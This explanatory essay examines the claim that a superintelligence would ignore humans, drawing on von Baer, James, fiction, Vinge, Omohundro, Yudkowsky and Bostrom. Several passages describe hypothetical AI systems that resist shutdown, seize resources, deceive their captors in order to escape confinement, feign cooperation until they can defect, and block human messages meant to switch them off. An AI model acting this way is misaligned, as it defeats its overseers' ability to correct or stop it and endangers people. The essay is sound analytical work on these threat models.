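# Would a superintelligence ignore humans? Indifference, the comparison with trees, and speed of thought

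## The claim that a superintelligence would ignore humans

A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. People who write about superintelligence mostly argue over whether it would help humanity or turn on it. A smaller group thinks it would leave humans alone, because it would have its own affairs and find humans too slow or too simple to bother with. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a much worse outcome in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They meet the idea often enough that *Its Favorite Things*, a page of the book's online supplement, lists "Why wouldn't AI just leave us alone?" among the questions the book addresses.

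In *Artificial, Intelligent, and Completely Uninterested in You* (2012), the novelist Tracy R. Atkins objects that the debate considers only friendly and unfriendly machines, and proposes a third kind that takes no interest in humanity at all. Atkins compares this indifference to the way people treat ants. Hardly anyone tries to talk to ants, fights them, or helps them build a better mound, and a person who woke up next to an anthill would move somewhere else. Atkins suggests that a machine's interest in humans may shrink as the gap in intelligence widens, so a machine that starts out friendly or hostile might become indifferent.

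Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks behind much speech recognition, gives a different reason in *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the consulting firm BCG. He says most beings are interested in beings like themselves, such as politicians in other politicians and frogs in other frogs, because they can work with them or compete against them. He concludes that superintelligent AIs will be interested mostly in one another, and that being smarter than humans will give them no more reason to kill humans than people have to kill ants.

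*when machines won't need us anymore* (2025), a post on the blog World of Weird Things, describes a machine that wakes up, concludes that it and humans are incompatible, and withdraws into a virtual universe of its own making, without hating anyone. The blogger thinks this might be the most likely result of building an intelligence far above the human level.

An essay published by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, has the whole argument in one place, and it is the version that leans hardest on speed. Its AIs live a million times faster than people do, cannot interact with them in any way that means something to an AI, and so have no reason to interfere much in human affairs. Laid out in order, the argument has three steps:

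1. The speed step: the machine will think thousands or millions of times faster than humans.
2. The disinterest step: beings that slow will hold no interest for it.
3. The safety step: what holds no interest for it, it will leave unharmed.

### The speed step

Speed is not part of what "superintelligence" means. Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, uses the word for AI whose intelligence far exceeds human intelligence across the board. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in requiring that a superintelligence be vastly smarter than human experts in virtually all respects, including writing novels and persuading people. A pocket calculator is better than any accountant at arithmetic, but it isn't a superintelligence because it can do nothing else. A superintelligence would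 also be better than the accountant at spotting fraud and calming a client. The claim that it would think faster than humans therefore needs its own support.

The IEET essayist takes the figure of a millionfold speedup in thought from unnamed computer scientists. At that speed, one human day would last about 2,700 years for the machine (the essay rounds this to 3,000), and people would look like "slightly faster versions of trees".

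The step is true only if the factor applies to a single line of thought, from question to conclusion. A million copies of a program that thinks at human pace will do a million times the work, but each copy still hears speech at the ordinary rate, and people don't seem slow to it. The step also requires that faster hardware produce faster thinking, which is less obvious than it sounds. Muehlhauser (2012) argues that vastly superhuman AI may well follow soon after human-level AI, but expressly declines to assume that faster computers mean faster thought.

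In the passages above, Atkins and Schmidhuber don't rely on the speed step. Atkins starts from the gap in intelligence and Schmidhuber from the lack of likeness, and either would lead to disinterest even if the machine thought no faster than a person. So if the speed step failed, only the IEET version would fail with it.

### The disinterest step

Whether a machine could have any interest in humans depends on its goals, which writers on AI divide into two kinds. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal. If a man catches a bus to visit his sister, the visit is his final goal and catching the bus is an instrumental one, so he loses interest in the bus if a neighbour offers him a lift.

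A machine could value humans for their own sake or only as a means to something else. Schmidhuber once argued for building superintelligent AIs with the single overriding goal of finding simple explanations for everything they observe. He expected such machines to value people because people produce science and art. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, another page of the book's supplement, retells an objection Yudkowsky made to him at a conference in 2009. Under that goal, people would be only a means to simple explanations. The machine could instead build many devices that each generate complicated-looking data from a short seed and then reveal the seed. It would collect simple explanations thousands or millions of times faster this way than by keeping humans around to talk to.

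The example shows how much the disinterest step has to rule out. The machine's final goals must not mention people. People must also be of no use to it as a means, or of less use than the alternatives. And they must not be in its way, because it would be interested in them for as long as they were. Schmidhuber's remark about frogs supports the same point. If rivals and partners are interesting because they share goals, then a machine that wanted something humans also want would have a reason to watch them. Schmidhuber has not held to one answer. The Hindu took the headline *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* from him.

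The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, holds that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. A better navigation app, for example, finds a quicker route without changing where the driver wants to go. People usually cite the thesis against the hope that a very clever machine would be kind because it is clever, but it applies equally to the idea that such a machine would be bored by humans because it is clever. If the thesis is right, a machine far above the human level could as easily have a final goal that is entirely about humans, kindly or otherwise, as one that leaves them out. In that case, the disinterest step needs a premise about which goals the machine will actually have, and that can't be inferred from the size of the gap in intelligence.

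The version of the claim that starts from speed also requires the machine to live mostly in its own thoughts. A machine that grows crystals or waits for deliveries spends much of its time at the pace of the physical world, as humans do. The IEET essayist addresses this by supposing that the AIs have a purely mental life, with little connection to their surroundings.

### The safety step

People who accept the safety step tend to support it in one of two ways. Some argue that the machine would move far away from humans. In an interview reported in Axios' *Computers to be smarter than man by 2050, says AI expert* (2017), Schmidhuber says that AIs will see little point in staying in our part of the biosphere and will go where the resources are, colonising the Milky Way within a couple of million years. Zeljko Svedic, a Croatian software entrepreneur, describes a machine that goes first to the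 Arctic and then to the stars.

Others argue that a superintelligence could stay on Earth and still ignore humans, because its needs would be easy to meet. The IEET essayist accepts that AIs will want matter and energy for storage, power and computing, but expects a coming abundance to meet those needs easily, and calls the fear that AIs might see people as raw material "silly".

Either way, the step is true only if the machine's activities never interfere with what humans need to live, or if the machine works around those needs when they do. Critics doubt the first condition because most goals require resources. World of Weird Things' *would an artificial superintelligence just leave humanity alone?* (2015), a reply to Svedic, argues against him that humans control the space and energy the machine would need and may not be willing to give them up, so a machine that does not cooperate with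 people is more likely to end up in conflict with them than to separate from them. Ten years later, the same blog called withdrawal perhaps the most likely outcome. In the later post, the machine declines to fight over resources, but the post does not explain where the virtual universe would get its electricity.

Schmidhuber's views also complicate this step. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he expects AIs to have many different goals, often at least partly in conflict with human ones, and expects physics and the supply of resources to determine which AIs multiply. This is hard to reconcile with the ant comparison. The two answers are consistent only if the AIs that conflict with humans lose out or fight elsewhere.

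### Four attitudes, and a builder with an anthill

"Ignore" is a vague word, and some of the argument's appeal comes from that vagueness. A machine might take any of four attitudes to humans, the same four a builder might take to an anthill on his plot.

| Attitude | Does the machine know that humans are there? | How much does their fate count? | The builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility | Yes | Harm to them is a gain | Hates ants and digs up the nest to be rid of them |
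| Care | Yes | Harm to them is a loss | Shifts the foundations, or moves the nest first |
| Indifference | Yes | Not at all, for or against | Sees the nest and digs where the plan says |
| Inattention | No | The matter never comes up | Never looks down |

Hostility here means wanting humans harmed for its own sake. A machine that destroyed people because they were about to switch it off would not be hostile in this sense, just as doctors who fought smallpox to save lives were not hostile to the virus.

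Atkins's third kind of machine covers both of the bottom rows, and other writers also fail to separate them. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on how unequal species tend to end up coexisting, predicts that an AI whose goals differ from ours would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them, or pay them no attention at all. It compares the last case to the way humans give no thought to plankton. It then lists rainforest plants and animals as another example of indifference, and adds that they are considerably worse off for it. Plankton belong mostly in the bottom row of the table, but the rainforest belongs in the row above because the people who clear it know that it is there.

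Humans who ignore ants may leave them unharmed or kill them, depending on whether the ants are in the way. When someone says that humans ignore ants, the case that comes to mind is harmless, such as a builder walking across a field without noticing the anthill. If he later buys the field and a survey shows the nest where the foundations have to go, he will destroy the colony. He bears the ants no grudge, but he gives them no weight when he decides where to dig.

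Anyone who argues that a superintelligence will ignore people because people ignore ants has probably made two substitutions. One is treating inattention as indifference. The evidence comes from the walk, when the builder had not noticed the nest, but the conclusion is about a machine that knows humans exist. It would almost certainly know this, because humans made it and it is better than any expert at finding things out. In the IEET essay, it follows human communications closely enough to catch the order for a nuclear launch.

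The other substitution replaces "He has no wish to harm the ants" with "The ants will not be harmed." The first statement is true on both days, but the second is true only on the first day, because the builder's motives do not determine what happens to the field. The 2015 post in World of Weird Things gives a similar example in which people building a launch pad might destroy a hive or two of bees, with no ill feeling and no more hives than necessary.

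Schmidhuber can fairly reply that builders never disturb most anthills, and he points out to BCG that ants still far outnumber humans. That is true of ants in general, but it doesn't help a colony that lives where a building's foundations are laid. The argument doesn't settle whether humanity, which has only one planet, is more like ants in general or like that one colony, and how reassuring the comparison is depends heavily on the answer.

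### What "ignored" could turn out to mean

The attitudes describe the machine, not what happens to people, so someone who says that a superintelligence would ignore us could be predicting any of three outcomes for us.

A superintelligence that ignored humans might leave them untouched. In the 2025 post, the machine disappears into its own world, and the worst injury is to human pride. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* ties this outcome to the AI's goal. An AI that wanted only to master Go, or to make its own kind of art, might leave human society as it was, and people might never learn that it existed.

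Humans might instead stay alive with less land, energy or freedom than before. This would happen if a machine covered the deserts with solar panels and left the towns alone. The IEET essay presents another such future as good news. Its AIs disable or redirect nuclear missiles, act against climate change to protect the infrastructure they run on, and otherwise leave people to live much improved lives. They also watch the internet for human decisions that threaten them. People are safe and comfortable, but they can no longer switch the AIs off, because an AI blocks any message carrying a decision to cut its power supply.

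A superintelligence that ignored humans might still kill them as a by-product of its work. The essay on unequal species that describes the Go-playing AI also describes one that wants to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere for an astrophysics experiment. This AI has nothing against anyone, but civilisation may not survive the work. *But why would the AI kill us* discusses why an AI would not leave people alone and mine asteroids, given how little of the universe's energy is on Earth. It first argues that if the AI encloses the Sun in a Dyson shell, a hypothetical swarm or shell of collectors that captures nearly all its light, the biosphere freezes, even if the AI never disturbs the ground.

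## Thought experiments about faster and slower minds, 1860 to 1993

In October 1860, the zoologist Karl Ernst von Baer, known for his work on embryos, described how living things would seem to stand still to a quick enough observer. He was lecturing at the opening of the Russian Entomological Society, and the text is in *Reden gehalten in wissenschaftlichen Versammlungen*, a volume of his speeches.

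Von Baer argued that living things are always changing, even when people can't see it. Someone can look at an animal hundreds of times in a minute, see no change, and take it for something fixed. In that minute it has breathed, lost some substance, built some more, and moved a minute further from germ to death. Von Baer blamed the mistake on the unit in which people measure time. Days and years come from the outside world, but people judge them by the time they need to become aware of a sensation. He put this at about a sixth of a second, and at least a tenth, which gives a person six to ten moments of experience per second.

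He then imagined changing the unit while the rest of nature stayed the same. A life of 80 years becomes a thousand or a million times shorter or longer, but the person always has the same number of heartbeats and perceptions.

| Pace of life compared with ours | Length of life | The Sun | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times faster | 29 days | Rises 29 times | Summer or winter is only a report in old books |
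| 1,000,000 times faster | 40 to 42 minutes | Sinks a little during one lifetime | Plants never change and animals never seem to move |
| 1,000 times slower | 80,000 years | Crosses the sky in a minute and is gone for half a minute | Grass grows visibly and mushrooms appear ready-made |
| 1,000,000 times slower | 80 million years | A glowing arc | A year of growth and decay takes about 31 heartbeats |

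The man who lives for 29 days can watch a musket ball fly past. If he is born at new moon, he sees the Moon grow full and then wane, and in old age he says that it has gone for good and the nights will stay dark. His ancestors wrote of a time when water froze and the trees had no leaves, but he doubts them, much as people in 1860 doubted that ice had once covered whole countries.

The man who lives for 40 minutes is worse off. He is born at six on a summer evening, and by the end of his life he notices that the sun, which seems to be the source of all warmth, is sinking. He warns his grandchildren that in a generation or two it will disappear and everyone will freeze. Watching a flower open would take half his life. He can't see animals move and can at most work out that they have moved, as people do with the stars. Only other humans seem truly alive to him, and von Baer supposes that he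 would find the rest of nature bleak and boring.

Von Baer's scenario matches the one in the IEET essay, with short-lived people in place of AIs, and the arithmetic is correct. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second would cover about 12 centimetres in what felt like a day to a mind a million times faster, which is the pace of a fast-growing vine. Von Baer also partly anticipated the disinterest step, since his observer is bored. But the observer is bored by slow things that make no difference to him. The Sun would take nearly four years of his own time to move by its own width, yet he has kept track of it all his life because he depends on it.

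As the difference in speed grew, fast and slow people would lose the ability to hear each other well before they lost the ability to see each other. Von Baer put the range of human hearing at about 15 to 18,000 vibrations per second. For the 29-day man, the highest of these sounds would vibrate 18 times between one heartbeat and the next, and would be among the deepest notes he could hear. An ordinary speaking voice, at one or two hundred vibrations per second, would be far below his range, and his own voice would be far too high for us. The 40-minute man would hear none of the sounds we hear. The lecture doesn't describe anyone trying to talk to people of a different speed, but without instruments neither side would hear the other.

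Von Baer's slowed observers would see plants change. At a thousandth of our pace, a year feels like eight and three-quarter hours. In about half that time the snow melts and the trees come into leaf, bear fruit and go bare again, and only the trunks of the larger trees seem to last. At a millionth of our pace, a single perception takes nearly two days, so a year holds 189 of them. Von Baer thought the slow observers had the truer view and that a fast mind would understand less of the living world. He argued that nature has unlimited time to work in, so a unit of time that shows constant change is closer to the facts than one that shows fixed objects.

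### How long a second feels

William James retold these calculations in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He asked what would happen if people could distinguish 10,000 events in a second, instead of barely 10, and lived a thousandth as long. The chapter is online at Classics in the History of Psychology.

James makes two mistakes in retelling von Baer's thought experiment. He says that an observer a thousand times faster than us could not see animals move, but von Baer correctly said this only of an observer a million times faster. To the thousandfold observer, a walking man would seem to cover 1.4 millimetres per second, roughly the speed of a garden snail, which people can see moving. James also says that winters and summers would be "like quarters of an hour" to a being a thousand times slower than us, but a three-month season would seem to last a little over two hours. The first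 mistake matters more for the comparison with trees, because it makes a thousandfold speedup look as isolating as a millionfold one.

James distinguished more carefully than von Baer between how many events a creature can tell apart in a second and felt duration, which is how long a stretch of time seems to the creature. The whole comparison depends on this distinction. He thought that creatures might differ enormously in both respects.

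James's example is hashish, which can make the start of a sentence seem ages ago by the time the speaker reaches the end. He supposes that the drug lets a man notice ten stages in a process where he used to notice one, and also makes each impression fade ten times as fast. The short stretch that the man feels as "now" then holds as many events as before and feels as long, but nine-tenths of what it used to cover has passed into memory. Each word seems to go by at a tenth of its usual speed. If impressions faded faster but the man could tell no more stages apart, his "now" would shrink, and James noticed something like this in himself when he was extremely tired. On this account, finer perception alone would not produce slow motion either.

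Biologists have since measured how finely many animals perceive time, usually by critical flicker fusion, the rate at which a flashing light starts to look steady. They train an animal to tell a flashing light from a steady one, or record the electrical response of its eye, and raise the rate until the difference disappears. Kevin Healy and colleagues, who compared vertebrates in 2013, found that small animals with a fast metabolism tend to see faster flicker than large, slow ones. Von Baer had guessed at a similar pattern from the pulse. Because a rabbit's heart beats twice as fast as a man's and an ox's about half as fast, he concluded that rabbits live through considerably more than oxen in the same time. But the spread among vertebrates is only about tenfold, far less than his factor of a thousand.

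Flicker rates are weak evidence of how long a second feels, as the figures James collected for the human senses show. The eye can separate at most 20 to 30 flashes per second when they fall on the same spot (modern figures for bright light are higher), while the ear can still separate 132 beats per second. If these rates determined how long a second felt, the same second would have to feel at least four times as long to a person's ears as to their eyes. A camera that takes a thousand frames per second can separate faster flashes than any human eye can, and nobody thinks that a second feels long to the camera.

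The philosopher Herbert Spencer, whom James quotes, believed that a gnat beats its wings ten or fifteen thousand times a second, that each beat requires a separate nervous action, and that the gnat probably notices each one as a man notices a quick movement of his arm. If so, a given event must seem to last much longer to the gnat than to a man. This conclusion depends on the gnat noticing the beats, and people don't notice most of what their own nerves do.

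The same gap exists for machines. The speedup factor is the number of seconds of human thinking that a machine does in one second of clock time. From a factor of a million, we could work out how much thinking the machine does while a person finishes a sentence, but not whether the wait feels long to it, or feels like anything. Someone who defends the disinterest step could reasonably reply that the argument doesn't need boredom, because a machine that feels nothing may still have better things to do than wait. But a machine with plenty to do can still check now and then whether the person has finished.

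### Fast minds among slow ones in fiction

In H. G. Wells's 1901 story *The New Accelerator* (Standard Ebooks edition), Professor Gibberne invents a drug that speeds up the whole body. He and the narrator take it and walk among their neighbours by the sea at Folkestone. They experience half an hour in about a second, a speedup of roughly 1,800 times. To them, a bee moves past as slowly as a sluggish snail, and the band's music becomes a low, wheezy rattle, much as von Baer's calculations about sound would predict.

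The two men pay attention to the people around them. They walk round a stationary charabanc, a kind of open coach, and examine the passengers. They laugh and make faces at them, then feel "a sort of disgust" and turn away. The narrator looks back at the crowd and feels superior, though he knows this is absurd. Then Gibberne spots the yappy lapdog of the woman next door. He grabs it by the neck and runs for the cliff, stops when the friction of the air begins to scorch his trousers, and flings the dog over the crowd. When the drug wears off, the dog drops through a lady's parasol.

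Gibberne already dislikes the dog at ordinary speed, and the drug lets him act on that dislike without anyone seeing. The men also accidentally singe a windowsill and burn a patch of turf.

Later in the story, the narrator takes measured doses at home and writes the whole account in one sitting, from 6:25 to about half past. He ignores everyone in Folkestone for those five minutes because he wants to finish writing and has no wish to go out. He took the same drug on the day of the dog, but now he wants to do something different with the time.

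Robert Forward's novel *Dragon's Egg* (1980) imagines an entire civilisation of fast minds. The cheela live on the surface of a neutron star, about a million times faster than the humans who study them from orbit. By von Baer's arithmetic, a human-length life at that pace would last about 40 minutes, so a conversation with the ship can easily outlast whoever started it. The cheela keep it going across generations because they learn science from what the humans send. They soon overtake their teachers. Although humans are almost motionless to them, the cheela then help them because they owe them something. They leave much of what they know in encrypted form, so that people will have to make discoveries of their own before they can read it.

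The machine in Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* parts from humanity, but speed has little to do with it. Lem published the first of its lectures in 1973, according to Telltale Books' *Golem’s Inaugural Lecture*. According to an encyclopaedia entry, *Golem XIV*, the machine uses graphs to show that its intellect is leaving human beings behind, including Einstein and Newton. Golem is itself far below another machine, Honest Annie. According to *To Hear the Other*, an article that discusses the book, Golem adjusts its speech for human listeners, but they still can't follow. It realises that it can't make inhuman words comprehensible to them. The lecture halls gradually empty and people try to talk to it less and less, so they seem to lose interest in the machine at least as much as it loses interest in them.

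Lem also made fun of visitors who look for signs that Golem cares about them. The book includes mock instructions for people who come to talk to Golem. According to an excerpt on the author's website, Lem.pl, a jump in power consumption usually means that Golem has switched to other research groups, not that it has become more interested. The machine draws at least several dozen kilowatts, while a human brain uses five to eight watts, so it has enough capacity to hold several conversations at once without caring about any of them.

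The parting is worth little as a forecast. In remarks on the same site, Lem says that readers should take it with tongue in cheek, and that he is a misanthrope, though less of one than Golem. But he saw, long before Atkins, that a machine could find people uninteresting even if it did not find them slow.

### Faster minds and better minds

By the early 1990s, some computer scientists were discussing minds like these as machines that someone might soon build. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, reports that most participants at an August 1992 workshop agreed with an estimate by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought that the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single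 neurons do far more than people generally believe, in which case those computers might be ten billion times too weak.

These are estimates of computing power, which produces speed only if a program can use it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that the programming would be the hard part, with many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. In that case, a program of human ability could run faster than a human from its first day. Vinge also mentions the reverse, a mind of human ability on hardware too weak for it, which would be "literally slow".

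Vinge's best-known example of a fast mind is a prisoner. Some engineers hoped to keep a superhuman machine safe by confining it and using only the results it produced. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house with limited data access to the outside. The prisoner's masters think a million times more slowly than he does. Given some years of his own time, Vinge argues, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. Three years for the prisoner would be about a minute and a half for his masters, and a five-second sentence from one of them would last 58 days for him.

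The prisoner studies his masters for years because they control the door, so slowness alone does not make people uninteresting. He is in the same position as von Baer's 40-minute man watching the Sun. A machine still under human control would have the same reason to watch people, and a high speedup factor would give it more time to do so. The prisoner may well lose interest once he is out, but by then he has spent years working against his captors' wishes, and the safety step would have to cover those years too.

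Speed can also benefit people, if the machine wants to look after them. Vinge describes a willing slave a thousand times as capable as a human, which could satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. He calls this a wonderful dream but doubts that it would last, because rules strict enough to make such a machine safe would also make it less able than machines without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous kind.

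Vinge calls the prisoner's advantage weak superhumanity, meaning a mind of human quality that runs faster. He doubts that such a mind would last more than a few weeks of outside time, though at a millionfold speedup three weeks would be more than 57,000 years to the prisoner. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind, but he admits it is hard to say what that would be like. To illustrate the difference, he imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. At the same speedup, those thousand years would take about nine hours.

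Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence rests on the weak model, but that thinking about the strong one would give the best guesses about the future. If he is right, the comparison with trees starts from speed, which is the less important difference. A strongly superhuman machine might find people as limited as people find dogs. But people don't generally ignore dogs, since they breed them, use them for work and sometimes have them put down.

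Vinge considered how people treat animals when he asked how bad such a future could be. He thought human extinction was possible but perhaps not the most frightening prospect. He wrote that a world of superhuman minds would still have uses for minds of human ability, and might run some of them as components in larger systems just to process signals. In response he offered only a rule proposed by the statistician I. J. Good, which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge thought it was a wonderful idea, but most of his friends didn't believe in it, and he conceded that it is hard to explain what the stronger side would gain.

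## Why indifference came to be seen as dangerous, 2008 to 2014

Vinge's prisoner studies his masters because they control the door. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any powerful machine, whatever its final goals, would have similar practical reasons to concern itself with the world around it. He asked what a machine would need, whereas earlier writers had mostly asked how it would regard people. Yudkowsky and Bostrom developed the same argument over the next six years, and it remains the main reply to the safety step.

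### A robot that plays chess

Omohundro's example is a chess-playing robot, which hardly anyone would think to fear. In a talk given in Memphis in March 2008 and published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he says that unless its builders are very careful, the robot will behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He says it will resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources, although nobody programmed it to do so.

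The robot chooses whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. It can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it acts to prevent that. More space, time, energy and matter would help it play more or better chess, so it tries to get them. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later text on Omohundro's website, adds money, which the robot could spend on chess books and tutors. Because its goal is only about chess, the robot has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts.

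Omohundro expects that machines able to rewrite themselves will become more single-minded. He describes a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who could therefore circle between them for ever, spending time and energy without ending up better off. People and animals come under pressure to lose such faults only when a competitor exploits them, but a machine that can inspect its own design could look for all of them in advance. According to a theorem in economics, an agent with no such faults behaves as if it were maximising a single score, its utility function, averaged over what it thinks might happen. A chess-playing robot would also protect its utility function from change, because it would play less chess if it came to prefer draughts.

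Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is more cautious on this point. An agent that never bets, or never meets a clever bookmaker, loses little by being inconsistent, and removing the inconsistency takes effort. He also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner pull like hunger. Most people fill out their tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

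Omohundro's argument is about systems that act in the world and have become "sufficiently powerful". His robot would have to know that it runs on a computer, that people can turn the computer off, and that it can do something about this. People who expect a superintelligence to ignore us are also imagining a machine that knows at least this much. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a sceptical blog post from Utrecht University, takes Omohundro to be talking about AIs of the kind that already exist, for which the goal always justifies the means. On that reading, the argument fails for ordinary chess programs. They have been better than any human for years but have never tried to get money or avoid being turned off, because they consider only moves on the board.

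### The line about atoms

The best-known sentence in this literature is from *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter in an Oxford volume on global catastrophic risks. Yudkowsky (2008) writes that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

Yudkowsky next considers speed. He imagines an AI that thinks a million times faster than people and finds the physical world slow. It works out how to design proteins, orders them from laboratories, and uses them to build molecular-scale machinery that runs closer to its own speed. Yudkowsky allows a week for this, which is more than 19,000 years to the AI. Once it has the machinery, people have lost before they can finish thinking that they should do something. The IEET essayist starts from the same speedup but concludes that the machines will leave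 people alone, while Yudkowsky concludes that people will be unable to stop them. He presents the week as imagined, not as a forecast, and it depends on a kind of manufacturing that nobody has yet built.

The line about atoms is weak if taken literally. All living human bodies together weigh roughly 400 billion kilograms, less than a ten-trillionth of the mass of the Earth, and a machine that was short of carbon could find it more easily elsewhere. The IEET essayist, who calls the fear of becoming raw material silly, has a point about bodies. But people also occupy farmland, rivers and power stations, which are far more useful to a machine than bodies. In a reply to Yudkowsky, the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes a later version of the argument, in which leaving people alive has an opportunity cost because the machine gives up whatever else it could have done with the same resources.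 Caplan agrees that AIs are not "automatically nice". The size of the opportunity cost is a separate dispute.

The chapter also states that rebuilding the solar system is fatal to people if the AI doesn't take account of its effects on them. The danger therefore depends on indifference in the sense of the builder who sees the nest and still digs where the plan says.

### Humanity as the fast mind

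Yudkowsky also published a short story in May 2008, *That Alien Message*, in which humans are the fast minds. The average person in the story has an IQ of 140. One night, stars across the galaxy begin to brighten or dim, timed so that one change reaches Earth every second. Each change is one bit of a message. After a month and a half and 4,194,304 bits, the flickering stops, and scientists spend years looking for patterns. Ten years later a second set of bits arrives, and it fits a theory that the message is a series of pictures of objects moving in five-dimensional space.

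Thousands of years later, people can make out tentacles arranging themselves into signs, with which the aliens are trying to teach them the word "rock". Humanity concludes that it lives in a simulation on a computer in the aliens' universe, and that the aliens are not very bright. It studies their psychology, pretends to be stupid, and plans how to persuade them to let it out. It learns enough about the aliens to talk its way onto their version of the internet, which takes about half an hour by their clocks. It then tricks one of them into mixing the contents of some vials that arrive by post. These contain the parts for tiny machines, which at last let humanity act in the aliens' world at a reasonable speed.

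This takes three of the aliens' days, counted from their first attempt at speech, or half a billion years for the humans. The humans are therefore about 60 billion times faster, a far larger factor than any von Baer considered. The ten years between pictures would be about five thousandths of a second for the aliens.

Like Vinge's prisoner, the humans keep watching their slow observers because their plans depend on these aliens, who run the computer that contains the humans' whole world. To deal with the boredom, most of the humans stay frozen while a crew of nine geniuses runs the Earth. A machine could do much the same by pausing itself.

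Yudkowsky wrote the story to make a different point, that a good enough mind could learn far more from a little data than people imagine. Because it is fiction, it isn't evidence of what a real machine would do. The humans in it also have an unusually strong reason to study the aliens, who are their only route to the world outside. Their attention isn't reassuring about the safety step either, because they study the aliens in order to deceive them. Yudkowsky ends the story without saying what happened to the aliens once the humans no longer needed them.

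### Bostrom's two theses

Omohundro and Yudkowsky had argued largely by example, but Bostrom stated the reasoning as two general claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He listed five: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources.

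In discussing resources, he rejects an idea very close to the virtual universe that World of Weird Things described in 2025. He calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a superintelligence without social rivals would want only enough computing power to run its mind, "along with some virtual reality". More hardware would let the machine think faster and for longer. It could also keep backup copies, build defences, or fill its virtual worlds with more inhabitants, and such projects could easily use up more than one planet. This is a problem for the version of the argument that starts from speed, because a machine that values fast thinking has an obvious use for more computers, which need space and power.

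Bostrom adds that extra resources would become easy to obtain. If the machine could build a spacecraft that made copies of itself, it could gradually settle a large part of the universe after a single launch. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet would then have reason to collect matter from elsewhere, which it could use to build defences for the planet and computers to work out how best to run it. Schmidhuber's AIs also leave for the stars, but on Bostrom's account they could still use the Earth.

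He qualifies this in several ways. A machine without easy ways to gather resources might not try, and one that arrived late might have none to gather because rivals had taken everything within reach. His strongest claim is about a superintelligence that faces no serious opposition. IEET, which published the essay about trees, also ran a post on the convergence thesis. The post says the thesis makes a superintelligent AI's behaviour only slightly more predictable. Someone who accepts the thesis can expect the machine to seek energy, but can't tell where it will look first.

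Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought both theses to a much larger audience. It adds that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to shape the future as it liked. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, points out that Bostrom's defence of the orthogonality thesis relies on final goals that are stable and overwhelming, and that he seems to claim only that a machine could have such goals.

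### A machine that proves theorems

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) credits Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, with the example of an AI that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The AI may decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that search for a proof more efficiently. In the version in *Superintelligence*, the AI turns the whole solar system into computing hardware, including the atoms of the people who wanted the answer.

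Suppose, similarly, that a superintelligence's only final goal is to prove as many theorems as possible. It bears nobody any ill will, and its life consists almost entirely of thought.

More computers would let the machine look for more proofs at once, and computers need electricity, cooling and chips. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day, so a square kilometre receives about 100 megawatts on average. Solar panels that captured a fifth of this would run a 20-megawatt data centre. If people grow wheat on that land instead, it contributes nothing to the machine's goal.

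People could also get in its way. They own the fields and power stations, and they might cut off its electricity or build a second superintelligence that would use the same land for something else. Each possibility lowers the number of theorems the machine can expect to prove, so it has a reason to prevent them all. Bostrom makes both points in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

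Suppose the machine now compares two plans. In one, it builds data centres in the deserts and leaves the farmland alone. In the other, it takes the farmland too. It judges the plans only by how many theorems they lead to, so it chooses the second if that yields even one more. A famine doesn't count for or against either plan. People who say that the machine would have no reason to harm anyone are right that it has no wish to, but its goal also gives it no reason to spare the farmland.

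This might not be visible at first. While people controlled the electricity supply, the machine's best plan might be to prove theorems that they would pay for. Bostrom makes this point about a machine that calculates the digits of pi. It cooperates as long as that gets it the most digits, and stops as soon as it expects to get more by destroying humanity. A long period of harmless behaviour would therefore be little evidence of what such a machine would do once it no longer depended on people.

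### The argument as a theorem

Benson-Tilsen and Soares expressed this reasoning mathematically. Their model divides the universe into regions, each of which can be in various states. A machine acts in every region, and its options depend on its resources. It scores each region by its final state and chooses the plan with the highest total. The machine is indifferent to a region if every final state of that region gets the same score, which is almost exactly how the builder treats the ants.

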